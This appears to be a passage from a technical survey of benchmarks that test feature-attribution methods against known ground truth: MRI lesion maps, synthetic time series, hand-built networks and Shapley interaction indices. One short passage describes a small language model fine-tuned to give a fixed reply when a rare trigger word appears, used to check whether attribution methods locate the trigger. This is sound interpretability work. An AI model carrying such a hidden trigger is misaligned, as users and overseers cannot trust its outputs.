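Gjølbye and colleagues reduced the slices to 128×128 pixels and trained a convolutional network on 2,500 of them. That is too few samples to estimate covariances reliably for all 16,384 pixels, so PatternLocal and LIME scored superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The next table gives the average earth mover's distance (EMD) and the share of attribution outside the lesions. Lower is better for both. The last two columns include only the parts of each map that score above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

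| Method | EMD, full map | Share outside, full map | EMD, above 0.9 | Share outside, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
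| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 0.898 | 0.158 | 0.554 |

On full maps, PatternLocal barely improves on LIME, and every other method beats both. Even the edge filters do, although they miss the lesions in the published examples, where the boundaries are faint. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that applying the threshold is more realistic because people look at only the most important regions, and that low scores spread over many superpixels distort the comparison of full maps.

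Above the threshold, PatternLocal has the lowest EMD, but it places only 17 per cent of its attribution inside the lesions, compared with 46 per cent for integrated gradients. The two measures probably rank the methods differently because a slice can contain several lesions. PatternLocal keeps an average of 2.5 superpixels per slice, which can cover several lesions. A pixel-based map may keep only a few pixels, and even if all of them are inside lesions, the EMD includes the distance to move their attribution to the other lesions. The results of integrated gradients also vary greatly between slices, as expected if only a few pixels determine each result.

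The MRI data therefore support the claim that PatternLocal's strongest superpixels are better placed than LIME's, but not the paper's broader claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. The conference version's abstract also reports an experiment with brain recordings of imagined movements. It describes the resulting maps as physiologically plausible, but there is no known mask to check them against.

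### Tuning against the mask

Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the attribution methods on validation images, separately for every problem and signal weight. In each tuning run, they tried 200 combinations of settings and kept the one whose maps had the lowest average EMD from the ground-truth mask. They tested on separate images, so memorising particular masks didn't inflate the scores. But a user with a real scan has no ground-truth mask, so they couldn't tune the methods this way.

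The tuning also helped some methods more than others. PatternLocal had four adjustable settings: the width of LIME's kernel, the width and type of its own kernel, and the penalty λ. Integrated gradients had two, which mainly control numerical accuracy, LIME had one, and the gradient, DeepLIFT and the edge filters had none. With a squared penalty, λ doesn't affect PatternLocal's rescaled map, because it divides every score by the same number. But in the three-variable example, PatternLocal's kernel width alone can move the suppressor's share between 0 and 50 per cent.

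A more realistic test would fix the settings in advance, or tune them on one problem and apply them to another. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned for mean squared error instead of EMD, but this doesn't solve the problem because that error is also measured against the mask.

### Training data and moving patterns

PatternLocal needs representative training data around each input, which a hospital may not be allowed to share with the people who use its model. It also assumes that the same feature means roughly the same thing across samples. Gjølbye and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for medical images taken from standard views but doubtful for ordinary photographs.

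Moving patterns make this assumption harder to meet, even in a large dataset. If a RIGID shape can start at any pixel, the two shapes have about 24,000 possible combinations of position and rotation, so the 36,000 training images contain only one or two examples of each. A narrow kernel has too few matching samples to estimate a covariance, and a wide one averages over shapes in many places.

The lead on RIGID with white noise is therefore surprising. The lead may arise because averaging over many positions leaves a covariance matrix that blurs the surrogate's weights across an area about the size of a shape. This blurring would smooth out errors in individual pixels without any matching samples, but it would be more like SmoothGrad's noise reduction than recovering a pattern. The brain scans combine both situations, since the brains are roughly aligned from one slice to the next but the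 lesions are not.

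## Time series with a known informative window

In a time series, the informative features usually form a window of consecutive time steps. The experimenter can fix the window's position or draw a new one for each sample. A static map can be correct only if the window is fixed. Otherwise the map has to be equivariant, meaning that it shifts with the window.

An early benchmark, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), used synthetic samples whose informative features lie in a known box, for example in the middle of each sample. It found that methods that produce good attribution maps for images often produce poor ones for time series. When one channel scored highly at a time step, almost all the other channels did too. *XTSC-Bench* (2023) reuses the 2020 benchmark's data generator, which adds a constant to the box in one class and subtracts it in the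 other, so the classification problem is linear when the box is fixed.

The package xaitimesynth allows more varied patterns. Baer writes each series as

x = n + f,

where n is the background and f is the class-specific pattern. The background can be Gaussian, uniform or red noise (in which slow changes dominate), a random walk, a seasonal wave or a trend. The built-in patterns are a peak, a trough and a Gaussian pulse, but any generator can serve in either role. Here is a series of ten steps with a simple pulse:

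| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background n | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Pattern f | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Series x | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Steps 4 and 5 have the same value, but only step 5 is in the mask. At step 7, the noise hides the pulse almost completely.

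The package has eight scores for comparing a map with the mask. The table shows their values for the map (0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 6, 0, 0, 1, 0), which highlights two of the three steps.

| Score | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AUC-ROC | chance that a step in the window outranks one outside it | 0.79 |
| AUC-PR | precision, averaged over the steps in the window as the threshold falls | 0.77 |
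| Relevance mass accuracy | share of attribution in the window | 0.80 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | share of the top three steps in the window | 0.67 |
| Pointing game | whether the top step is in the window | 1 |
| Normalized attribution correspondence | average score in the window, in standard deviations above the map's mean | 0.93 |
| Mean absolute error | average gap between mask and map, with the map scaled to a maximum of 1 | 0.20 |
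| Mean squared error | the same with squared gaps | 0.15 |

### When a missing pattern defines the class

Suppose class 1 contains the pulse and class 0 only background. If the pulse is always at steps 5 to 7, a detector can compute x₅ + 3x₆ + x₇ and choose class 1 when the result exceeds 6. The result is 11.1 for the series above and 0.1 for its background alone. Low values at steps 5 to 7 are the evidence for class 0, so a correct map marks those steps in both classes. The same reasoning applies to the two-position masks for images.

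A detector for a pulse at a random position must take the best match over all positions. For the background alone, the best match is 2.3, at steps 3 to 5, where the noise happens to resemble a pulse. The score for class 0 is 6 − 2.3 = 3.7. Integrated gradients of this score, with a zero baseline, are (−0.1, −2.4, 0.2) at steps 3 to 5 and zero elsewhere. Their sum is −2.3, which is net evidence against class 0. The support for class 0 comes from the constant 6, which a flat series would also receive and which is not attributed to any input feature.

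A baseline that contains a pulse does give credit for the absence of one, but at the position of the baseline's pulse. Averaging over baselines with pulses at every position spreads the credit across the whole series. This is reasonable, because a pulse anywhere would have changed the class. A mask that records only inserted patterns is empty for a series without a pulse, so relevance mass accuracy is zero regardless of the attribution map. Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026) recognise that a model can learn a pattern's absence, and they describe separate masks for it. Their method, *CENDRe*, looks for recurring patterns in a network's internal activity.

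### Removal tests compared with the mask

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) checked whether removal tests agree with a known mask when both classes contain a pattern but it is weaker or shorter in one of them. Each series had 150 steps of white noise and one pattern at a random position: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In four datasets, the pattern's amplitude was 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1. In the other four, its length was 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1.

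Two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, were trained on 1,000 series per dataset. Test accuracy was at least 90 per cent, except for InceptionTime on pulses of different amplitude, where it was 72 per cent. The attribution methods were the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion.

The mask score was AUC-PR, rescaled so that a random map scores 0:

(AUC-PR − p)/(1 − p),

where p is the share of the series inside the window. For the ten-step example, this gives (0.77 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.67.

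The removal score was calculated from two runs that replaced time steps one at a time with zeros or fresh noise. One run started with the highest-ranked steps and the other with the lowest-ranked, and each replaced as many steps as the pattern contained. The score is the average difference in the model's confidence between the two runs, so a good map should have a high score.

The two scores were often higher for different classes. Averaged over methods and networks, the mask score was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the removal score was higher for class 0 in six. Rank correlations between the scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.291 across datasets and classes. The next table gives some individual results, with zeros as the replacement.

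| Data and network | Method | Mask score, class 0 | Mask score, class 1 | Removal score, class 0 | Removal score, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves of different amplitude, ResNet | Integrated gradients | 0.170 | 0.262 | 0.778 | −0.067 |
| Sine waves of different amplitude, ResNet | Occlusion | 0.308 | 0.681 | 0.561 | 0.231 |
| Pulses of different length, InceptionTime | Integrated gradients | 0.248 | 0.711 | 0.021 | 0.538 |
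| Pulses of different length, InceptionTime | Occlusion | 0.226 | 0.555 | 0.105 | 0.540 |

The scores rank the classes differently for ResNet but not for InceptionTime, so the data alone can't explain the reversal. It may happen because a series with its pattern removed belongs to neither class, but a two-class network must still assign it to one. If the network tends to assign such series to class 1, its confidence drops little for series from class 1, however good their maps are.

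The higher mask scores for class 1 are less surprising because its pattern is stronger or longer. The evidence for class 0 is partly the absence of a stronger pattern, as in the pulse example. If the attribution maps keep their signs, time steps in the window can count against class 0 and rank below the background.

With level shifts, the mask can also fail to match the features the model uses. Baer and colleagues suggest that attribution methods highlight the edges of a shift rather than the whole window, and that a model may legitimately rely on those edges. Standardizing each series by its own mean and standard deviation may also move information outside the mask, because a longer shift then lowers the rest of the series more. With shifts of height 2, the average background value becomes −0.31 in class 0 and −0.57 in class 1. A network can use this difference, but scoring against the mask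 counts any attribution to the background as a false positive.

The weak correlations therefore show that a removal score is a poor substitute for a mask score, but not which of the two better describes the network.

### Positive and negative scores that cancel

Another problem with removing several time steps at once is that their effects can cancel. Suppose four steps contribute 3, −3, 1 and 1 to a model's output, and a test removes the two steps that a map ranks highest. A map that correctly ranks the first two highest appears useless, because the output doesn't change. A map that ranks the last two highest appears better, because the output changes by 2.

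Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, propose removing the steps in order of absolute score and adding up the change after each removal:

CPD = Σₖ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁.

Here xₖ is the series after k removals, F gives the class probabilities, and CPD stands for cumulative prediction difference. Applying the same idea to the example's output gives the correct map a score of 3 + 3 = 6 and the other map a score of 1 + 1 = 2.

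Signed and absolute integrated gradients scores ranked differently depending on the test when a model used hospital records to predict whether patients would die. The older test removed the top 10 per cent of points together and measured how often the model kept its original prediction, with lower being better. The model did so for 85.5 per cent of patients with signed scores and 97.4 per cent with absolute scores. Absolute scores did better on CPD, however, at 0.342 compared with 0.248 for signed scores. Some recent methods for time series may therefore have done well on the older test because their scores all point in the same direction.

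CPD counts every change in the output, even those that later removals reverse, so erratic predictions on unfamiliar inputs can inflate it. Jang and colleagues warn that deliberately alternating positive and negative points would also inflate it.

The paper's attribution method, also called TIMING, modifies integrated gradients. Integrated gradients usually scales the whole series up together from a zero baseline, so every intermediate input has the same shape. TIMING keeps randomly chosen segments at their actual values while scaling the rest, and averages the results over many such choices. This shows how a time step matters when its relation to its neighbours is disrupted, and keeps the intermediate inputs closer to real data. Its scores, unlike those of integrated gradients, do not satisfy completeness.

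The synthetic tests used two datasets, Switch-Feature and State, in which a hidden state determines which channel matters at each moment. AUP and AUR are precision and recall averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1. The table shows Switch-Feature results for TIMING and four other methods. Two of these, Extrmask and ContraLSP, learn masks by optimisation.

| Method | CPD | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|
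| TIMING | 0.208 | 0.926 | 0.434 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.196 | 0.918 | 0.433 |
| LIME | 0.195 | 0.949 | 0.391 |
| Extrmask | 0.174 | 0.978 | 0.745 |
| ContraLSP | 0.158 | 0.970 | 0.851 |

The learned masks match the ground truth best, while TIMING has the highest CPD, only slightly ahead of integrated gradients. Part of the large gap in AUR may come from the scale of the attribution scores. For example, a window with two steps scored 1 and 0.5 has an AUR of 0.75, and squaring the scores lowers it to 0.625 without changing their ranking. On State, CPD agreed better with the ground-truth metrics. LIME had the highest CPD (0.163) and AUP (0.944), while Extrmask had only 0.055 and 0.557.

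### Classes that depend on two windows

Testing whether a method handles interactions between windows requires more than one pattern. *TimeSAE* (2026) describes SeqComb-UV, which inserts two separate trends into a series. The four classes are no trend, two rising, two falling, and one of each. A model has to find both windows to be certain of the class.

This structure is easier than XOR because one rising trend rules out two of the four classes. A model can also count rises and falls separately and compare the totals. An XOR version would put rise-rise and fall-fall in one class, and rise-fall and fall-rise in the other.

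In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods, including their own TimeX++, on SeqComb and two related datasets with a transformer classifier. SeqComb-MV spreads the trends over several channels. FreqShapes contains periodic patterns of different shapes and frequencies, and LowVar has a stretch with unusually low variance. AUPRC in the table is the same as AUC-PR.

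| Method | FreqShapes | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.752 | 0.576 | 0.330 | 0.869 |
| Dynamask | 0.220 | 0.442 | 0.314 | 0.139 |
| TimeX | 0.832 | 0.712 | 0.688 | 0.867 |
| TimeX++ | 0.891 | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.947 |

Integrated gradients do worse on the two SeqComb datasets than on FreqShapes, but the interaction may not be the reason, since the SeqComb series are also longer (200 steps rather than 50). On SeqComb-UV, their AUP was 0.816 and their AUR only 0.287, so they marked small parts of the windows fairly accurately, and a few steps can be enough to tell a rise from a fall.

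Their high score on LowVar contrasts with Katakam's result for multiplied patterns, which pull pixels towards zero. A low-variance stretch with values well away from zero would not have the same problem.

The visibility of the patterns matters here, as it did for moving tetrominoes. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ShapeX*, object that datasets such as FreqShapes insert patterns with unusually high amplitudes, which rewards methods that only highlight outliers. They generated series of 800 steps where the class depends on either the type or the number of inserted patterns, at normal or high amplitude. When the number defined the class, TimeX++ had a higher AUPRC for high-amplitude patterns than for normal ones with a transformer (0.64 against 0.37), but a lower one with a convolutional network (0.20 against 0.32).

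Studies of time series have mostly tested interactions and changing positions separately. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) uses logical gates to determine the class, but the gates' inputs stay in fixed positions. Baer and colleagues always place a single pattern at a random position in each series. SeqComb comes closest to combining interactions with changing positions, but its standard version has no counterpart with fixed windows.

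With the additive formula, the generator could insert two pulses, each upward or downward, and let the class depend on whether their directions agree. It could then produce one dataset with fixed windows and one with random windows. Unlike in XAI-TRIS, the two datasets would have the same amplitude and noise level, so results on them could be compared directly.

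## Networks built by hand to compute known functions

Very different models can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. For example, a network can classify every XOR sample correctly without computing x₁x₂, because many functions agree on those samples and differ elsewhere. If the attribution map of a trained network misses the intended features, the method may have failed or the network may have learned a different function. Lee and colleagues therefore set the weights in XAI-Units by hand, so that each network computes exactly the function that labelled its data. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test checks one small piece of a program.

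### How the networks work

The linear network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. It passes each input through a pair of ReLU units, which preserves the value because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The interaction network pairs a continuous feature x with a feature c that is 0 or 1 and determines the weight on x. In a credit model, for example, the weight on salary might depend on whether the client is young or old. Suppose the weight is 1 when c = 0 and 3 when c = 1. This formula needs only weighted sums and ReLUs:

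f(x, c) = 3x − 2·(ReLU(x − 100c) − ReLU(−x − 100c)).

When c = 0, the outer bracket equals x, so the output is x. When c = 1, the weight of 100 switches both units off for any x between −100 and 100, and the output is 3x.

In the conflicting-feature network, c cancels x completely. A normal temperature, for instance, usually lowers a patient's predicted risk, but it means little if the patient has just taken a drug against fever. The same switch produces this behaviour:

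f(x, c) = ReLU(x − 100c) − ReLU(−x − 100c),

which is x when c = 0 and 0 when c = 1. Other wirings are possible. These two fit the description in the package's reference page, XAI-Units' *model*, which lists no added constants for either network, and they account for the errors that Lee and colleagues measured.

The AND and OR networks take inputs of −1 (false) and 1 (true). AND returns the smallest input and OR the largest. For two inputs,

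min(a, b) = ½(a + b) − ½|a − b|,

where |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), and changing the minus before the last term to a plus gives the maximum. Users can combine AND, OR and NOT into any Boolean formula, including XOR. But the package has no correct scores for such formulas, because it is hard to define a baseline that suits all of them.

### Errors on built and trained networks

Lee and colleagues compared the built networks with ordinary networks trained on 2,600 samples of the same data. Each task had ten features, and the conflict task had ten additional cancelling features. The table shows the mean squared error between each map and the correct scores, averaged over five trials, with the built network first and the trained one second.

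| Method | Linear | Interaction | Conflict | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.094 / 0.066 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.044 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.010 / 0.045 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.355 / 0.187 |
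| LIME | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.064 / 0.072 |

Every method did well on the linear task. The errors for OR were nearly the same as those for AND, except that input times gradient had an error of 3.287 on the built network.

Integrated gradients fail on the hand-built conflict network because the gradient is zero all along the path from the baseline to the input. At x = 2 and c = 1, the two units receive 2 − 100 = −98 and −2 − 100 = −102, so both are off, and a small change to x or c has no effect. At any fraction α > 0 of the way from the zero baseline to this input, the units receive −98α and −102α, so they are off there too. Both features therefore score 0. Shapley sampling avoids this problem because it also runs the model with x present and c absent, where the output is 2.

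The lack of added constants also explains why integrated gradients and input times gradient have identical errors on the first three built networks. Without them, halving the input halves the output, so the gradient is the same at every point on the line from the zero baseline to the input, and the two methods give the same map.

### What the correct scores assume

Lee and colleagues define the correct scores for a pair of features by setting one to its baseline of 0, then the other, and recording the change in output at each step. In the interaction task, they set x to 0 first. At x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 6. Setting x to 0 lowers it to 0, and then setting c to 0 changes nothing, so the correct map is (6, 0). In the opposite order, setting c to 0 lowers the output from 6 to 2, and setting x to 0 lowers it to 0, which gives (2, 4). Shapley values average the two orders to get (4, 2),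 so even exact Shapley values differ from the correct map on this task.

In the conflict task, c is set to 0 before x. When x = 2 and c = 1, setting c to 0 raises the output from 0 to 2, and then setting x to 0 lowers it back to 0. The correct attribution map therefore assigns 2 to x and −2 to c.

A conflict is an interaction in which the weight on x falls to 0 when c = 1. If Lee and colleagues had used the same order as in the interaction task, the correct map would have been (0, 0), which is what integrated gradients return. The same behaviour thus earns the method a perfect score on one task and a poor score on the other. A good reason to prefer (2, −2) is that a doctor who sees (0, 0) can't tell that a drug is hiding a fever. But for the same reason, c would deserve some credit in the interaction task.

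Integrated gradients also depend on what the network does when c lies between 0 and 1, which never happens in the data. The interaction network could instead have a switch that opens when c = 1:

g(x, c) = x + 2·(ReLU(x − 100(1 − c)) − ReLU(−x − 100(1 − c))).

It and the smooth formula x + 2xc both give the same output as f on every valid input with x between −100 and 100. The next table compares the three at x = 2 and c = 1.

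| Function | Integrated gradients | Error against (6, 0) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, switch closes when c = 1 | (6, 0) | 0 | (4, 2) |
| g, switch opens when c = 1 | (2.08, 3.92) | 15.4 | (4, 2) |
| x + 2xc | (4, 2) | 4 | (4, 2) |

The perfect score of 0.000 therefore depends on how the builder wired the network. Setting the weights by hand determines the function the network computes, including its behavior between the data points, which the builder may choose without noticing.

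Training raised the error of integrated gradients from 0.000 to 0.084 on the interaction task and lowered it from 0.175 to 0.060 on the conflict task. Lee and colleagues attribute the generally higher errors to imperfect training, and suggest that the error on the conflict task fell because trained networks spread the conflict over several neurons. A simpler explanation for both changes may be that the trained networks' outputs change smoothly between c = 0 and c = 1, as x + 2xc does, so integrated gradients divide the joint effect much as Shapley values do. On the trained networks, the errors of integrated gradients are close to those of Shapley sampling, which are 0.074 on the interaction task and 0.068 on the conflict task.

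### Errors that come from the software

Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same quantity. Shapley sampling averages over random orders of the features. KernelSHAP runs the model with random sets of features present and fits a weighted linear formula to the outputs. If both use the same baseline, any difference between their errors must come from the estimation.

For the interaction task, the error of exact Shapley values is easy to calculate. When c = 1, each of the two scores is off by half of (w₂ − w₁)x, where w₁ and w₂ are the two possible weights. By default, the package draws weights evenly between −1 and 1 and continuous inputs from a normal distribution, according to XAI-Units' *datagenerator*. The page for this task, XAI-Units' *datagenerator.interacting_features*, adds that c is 0 half of the time. The expected error is then

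½ · ¼ · ⅔ = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

if every feature belongs to a pair, and 0.033 if only four of the ten do. Shapley sampling's 0.073 is compatible with either, because its standard deviation between trials was 0.067. Its error can come almost entirely from the rule that defines the correct scores. KernelSHAP's additional 0.055 can't.

The likely cause is a default setting. Lee and colleagues used Captum's *KernelShap*, which runs the model only 25 times per explanation unless the user asks for more. The SHAP and Alibi libraries default to 2,048 runs plus two per input, or 2,088 runs for the 20 inputs of the conflict task. If Lee and colleagues kept Captum's default, KernelSHAP had to estimate 20 scores from 25 runs. This is enough for a linear function, which the fitted formula can match exactly, but not for one with interactions.

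The other results fit this explanation. On the conflict task, exact Shapley values would have a quarter of the error of an empty map on each conflicting pair, or about 0.044 in total. KernelSHAP's error was 0.470, so about nine tenths of it comes from estimation. XAI-Units' *Quickstart* has a smaller demonstration with three conflicting pairs, where the gap nearly disappears. The errors there are 0.045 for KernelSHAP and 0.031 for Shapley sampling.

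In the AND task, the correct scores divide the change in output equally among the features that differ from the baseline, as exact Shapley values do. KernelSHAP's error of 0.355 therefore comes entirely from estimation, and is about four times the error of an empty map. With ten features there are only 1,024 possible sets, so calculating the exact values would have taken little compute.

A test on text shows a similar gap. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a rare trigger word appears in the prompt, then measured how much of the attribution each method gave that word. On the model version that responded most reliably, occlusion scored 1.000, Shapley sampling 0.669, KernelSHAP 0.135 and integrated gradients 0.040.

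Hand-built networks can also expose bugs in attribution code. In one such network, some features add the same amount to every class score. This doesn't change the class probabilities, so the features' attributions should be zero. Captum's DeepLIFT gave them large attributions, with an average error of 62.9, because it applied a normalisation step to the probabilities, whereas the original method applies it only to the class scores. Applying the step to the class scores instead reduced the error to 0.000. On trained networks, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, too small to raise suspicion.

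### Shapes on textured backgrounds

The image test in XAI-Units uses trained networks, so it is again uncertain what the model has learned. Lee and colleagues placed shapes on photographs of textures to make two datasets of 3,000 images each. In the balanced dataset, every shape appears equally often on every background. In the imbalanced one, each shape appears most often on one background, which a model can use as a shortcut. The mask covers the shape and a thin border around it, and the table lists the share of attribution inside the mask.

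| Method | Convolutional, balanced | Convolutional, imbalanced | Transformer, balanced | Transformer, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.944 | 0.522 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Input times gradient | 0.955 | 0.497 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.949 | 0.531 | 0.675 | 0.491 |

On balanced data, more than 90 per cent of the attribution fell inside the shape for the convolutional network, compared with about 70 per cent for the vision transformer. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer tends to focus less on local detail because it can combine distant patches from the first layer. The two networks had similar test accuracy, at 86 and 82 per cent. The transformer's lower share could mean that it used the background more or that its gradients were noisier, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. On imbalanced data, attribution to the background is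 probably correct, because the background helps predict the class.

The published description of the experiment doesn't give the position setting, so it is unclear whether the shapes moved. By default, XAI-Units' *datagenerator.image_generation* places shapes at random and doesn't rotate them. If Lee and colleagues kept these defaults, the maps followed a moving pattern fairly well. Each shape would also have covered at most about a tenth of the image, so even 70 per cent is far above a random map's share. The comparison didn't include an edge filter or any other baseline that doesn't depend on the model.

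### Other benchmarks based on known functions

The University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets* contain every combination of 12 Boolean features exactly once, for 4,096 samples per dataset. In the XOR dataset, the first two features determine the class and the other ten are irrelevant. Each sample comes with a list of its relevant features. Because the data are complete, an experimenter can check a trained network on every valid input, and flipping a feature always produces another sample in the dataset. The datasets leave the network's behaviour between 0 and 1 unspecified, as does XAI-Units.

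Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027), in *BEAM*, presented at a conference in August 2026, extend hand construction to image classifiers, both convolutional networks and vision transformers. They report four problems with widely used attribution methods:

- The maps are not equally accurate for pixels that count for a class and pixels that count against it.
- They highlight every instance of a concept, even if only some instances affect the output.
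- They explain non-linear relationships incorrectly.
- They don't show that an image belongs to a class because some feature is absent.

The last problem is consistent with the earlier calculation for a missing pulse, where the support for the class came from a constant that was not attributed to any input feature.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep trained models and measure the correct scores by intervention. Their framework covers silhouettes of artificial birds in 47 classes, time series that trace the outlines of these birds, and tables with three features. The models had F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.89, 0.63 and 0.98. A weak model doesn't invalidate the correct scores, which describe the model and not the task. The choice of intervention matters more. For images, it removes a whole body part. For tables, it lowers one feature by a hundredth of its range,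 which is close to measuring a gradient. The table's class depends on whether

0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125·sin(πx₃/2)

exceeds 0.6. At (1, 1, 1) the sum is 0.875, and lowering any feature by 0.01 barely changes it. All three correct scores are then close to zero, although setting x₁ to 0 would change the class. The image experiments also ran KernelSHAP with only 25 samples, compared with 1,500 for LIME.

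In the AGOP-IxG tests, Katakam took the correct scores from the true function but computed the maps on a fitted model. Besides the interaction task, the tests included a linear task and a sparse non-linear task, each with 20 features, 15 of them noise. AGOP-IxG placed the smallest share of attribution on noise, at 7 per cent in the linear task and 24 per cent in the non-linear one, compared with 16 and 41 per cent for SHAP and 25 and 45 per cent for integrated gradients.

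Input times gradient did worse than integrated gradients on both tasks, with 30 and 46 per cent on noise, even though the correct scores for the non-linear tasks are the input times the gradient of the true function. The method would give the correct scores by definition on a network built to compute that function exactly. Its errors therefore come from the difference between the true function and the fitted model, and a method that filters out this difference can score better while describing the fitted model less accurately.

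The rank correlations in these tests also can't reach 1. On the linear task, the 15 noise features all have a correct score of exactly zero, but a map from a trained network gives them slightly different scores. Even if such a map ranks the five true features perfectly, its rank correlation can't exceed 0.76, so AGOP-IxG's 0.707 and LIME's 0.696 are much closer to the best possible result than they appear.

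## Scoring pairs of features instead of single features

At the input (1, 1), Shapley values return the map (½, ½) for both the product x₁x₂ and the additive function (x₁ + x₂)/2. A score for the pair distinguishes the two functions. Write v for the model's output when only some features are present and the others have their baseline values. The pairwise difference is

v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither),

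which measures how much the effect of one feature changes when the other is present. With a zero baseline, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the product and 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0 for the additive function.

Pair scores also help with XOR on inputs of 0 and 1, where integrated gradients and Shapley values gave an empty map at (1, 1). The pairwise difference there is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. But at (1, 0) it is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0, because the second feature equals its baseline value. A random background fixes this for pairs, as it did for single features. The pair scores become −½ at (1, 1) and ½ at (1, 0).

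### Averaging over the other features

With more than two features, the difference depends on which other features are present. Call this set the context T and write

δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

The Shapley interaction index averages δᵢⱼ over all contexts that contain neither feature:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ_T (|T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)!) · δᵢⱼ(T).

The weights give every context size the same total influence. Shapley values already add up to the change in output, so adding pair scores to them breaks completeness. Other indices divide the output differently:

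- k-SII keeps Iᵢⱼ for each pair and subtracts half of it from the Shapley value of each of the two features. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, introduced it as n-Shapley values, which also cover larger groups.
- TreeSHAP interaction values, from Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, divide the output in the same way, but a fast algorithm computes them exactly for decision trees.
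- Shapley–Taylor, from Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, gives each feature only its effect when added first, v({i}) − v(∅). Its pair scores average δᵢⱼ with more weight on small contexts.
- Faith-Shap, from Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, chooses the scores whose sums best match v over all sets of features, using weighted least squares.
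- Integrated Hessians, from Janizek and colleagues, apply integrated gradients to integrated gradients. For two different features, the score is (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ.
- The H-statistic, from Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, scores a pair once for the whole dataset. It compares the model's average output as a function of both features, Fᵢⱼ, with the separate averages Fᵢ and Fⱼ, all centred at zero: H² = Σ(Fᵢⱼ − Fᵢ − Fⱼ)² / ΣFᵢⱼ².

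If the model has no interactions among three or more features, k-SII, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap agree exactly, but Integrated Hessians can differ from them. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Hessians give ½ to the pair and ¼ to each feature, although neither feature has an effect by itself.

The indices differ more on the product of four features. The table gives their scores when all four equal 1 and the baseline is zero.

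| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with the Shapley interaction index | 0.25 | 0.33 | 3 |
| k-SII | −0.25 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.20 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.06 | 0.13 | 1 |

Shapley–Taylor fits this example best because no feature has an effect alone. It also does better on a majority vote of three features, where the output is 1 if at least two are present. The pairwise difference is 1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index averages these values to zero, while Shapley–Taylor gives each pair ⅓.

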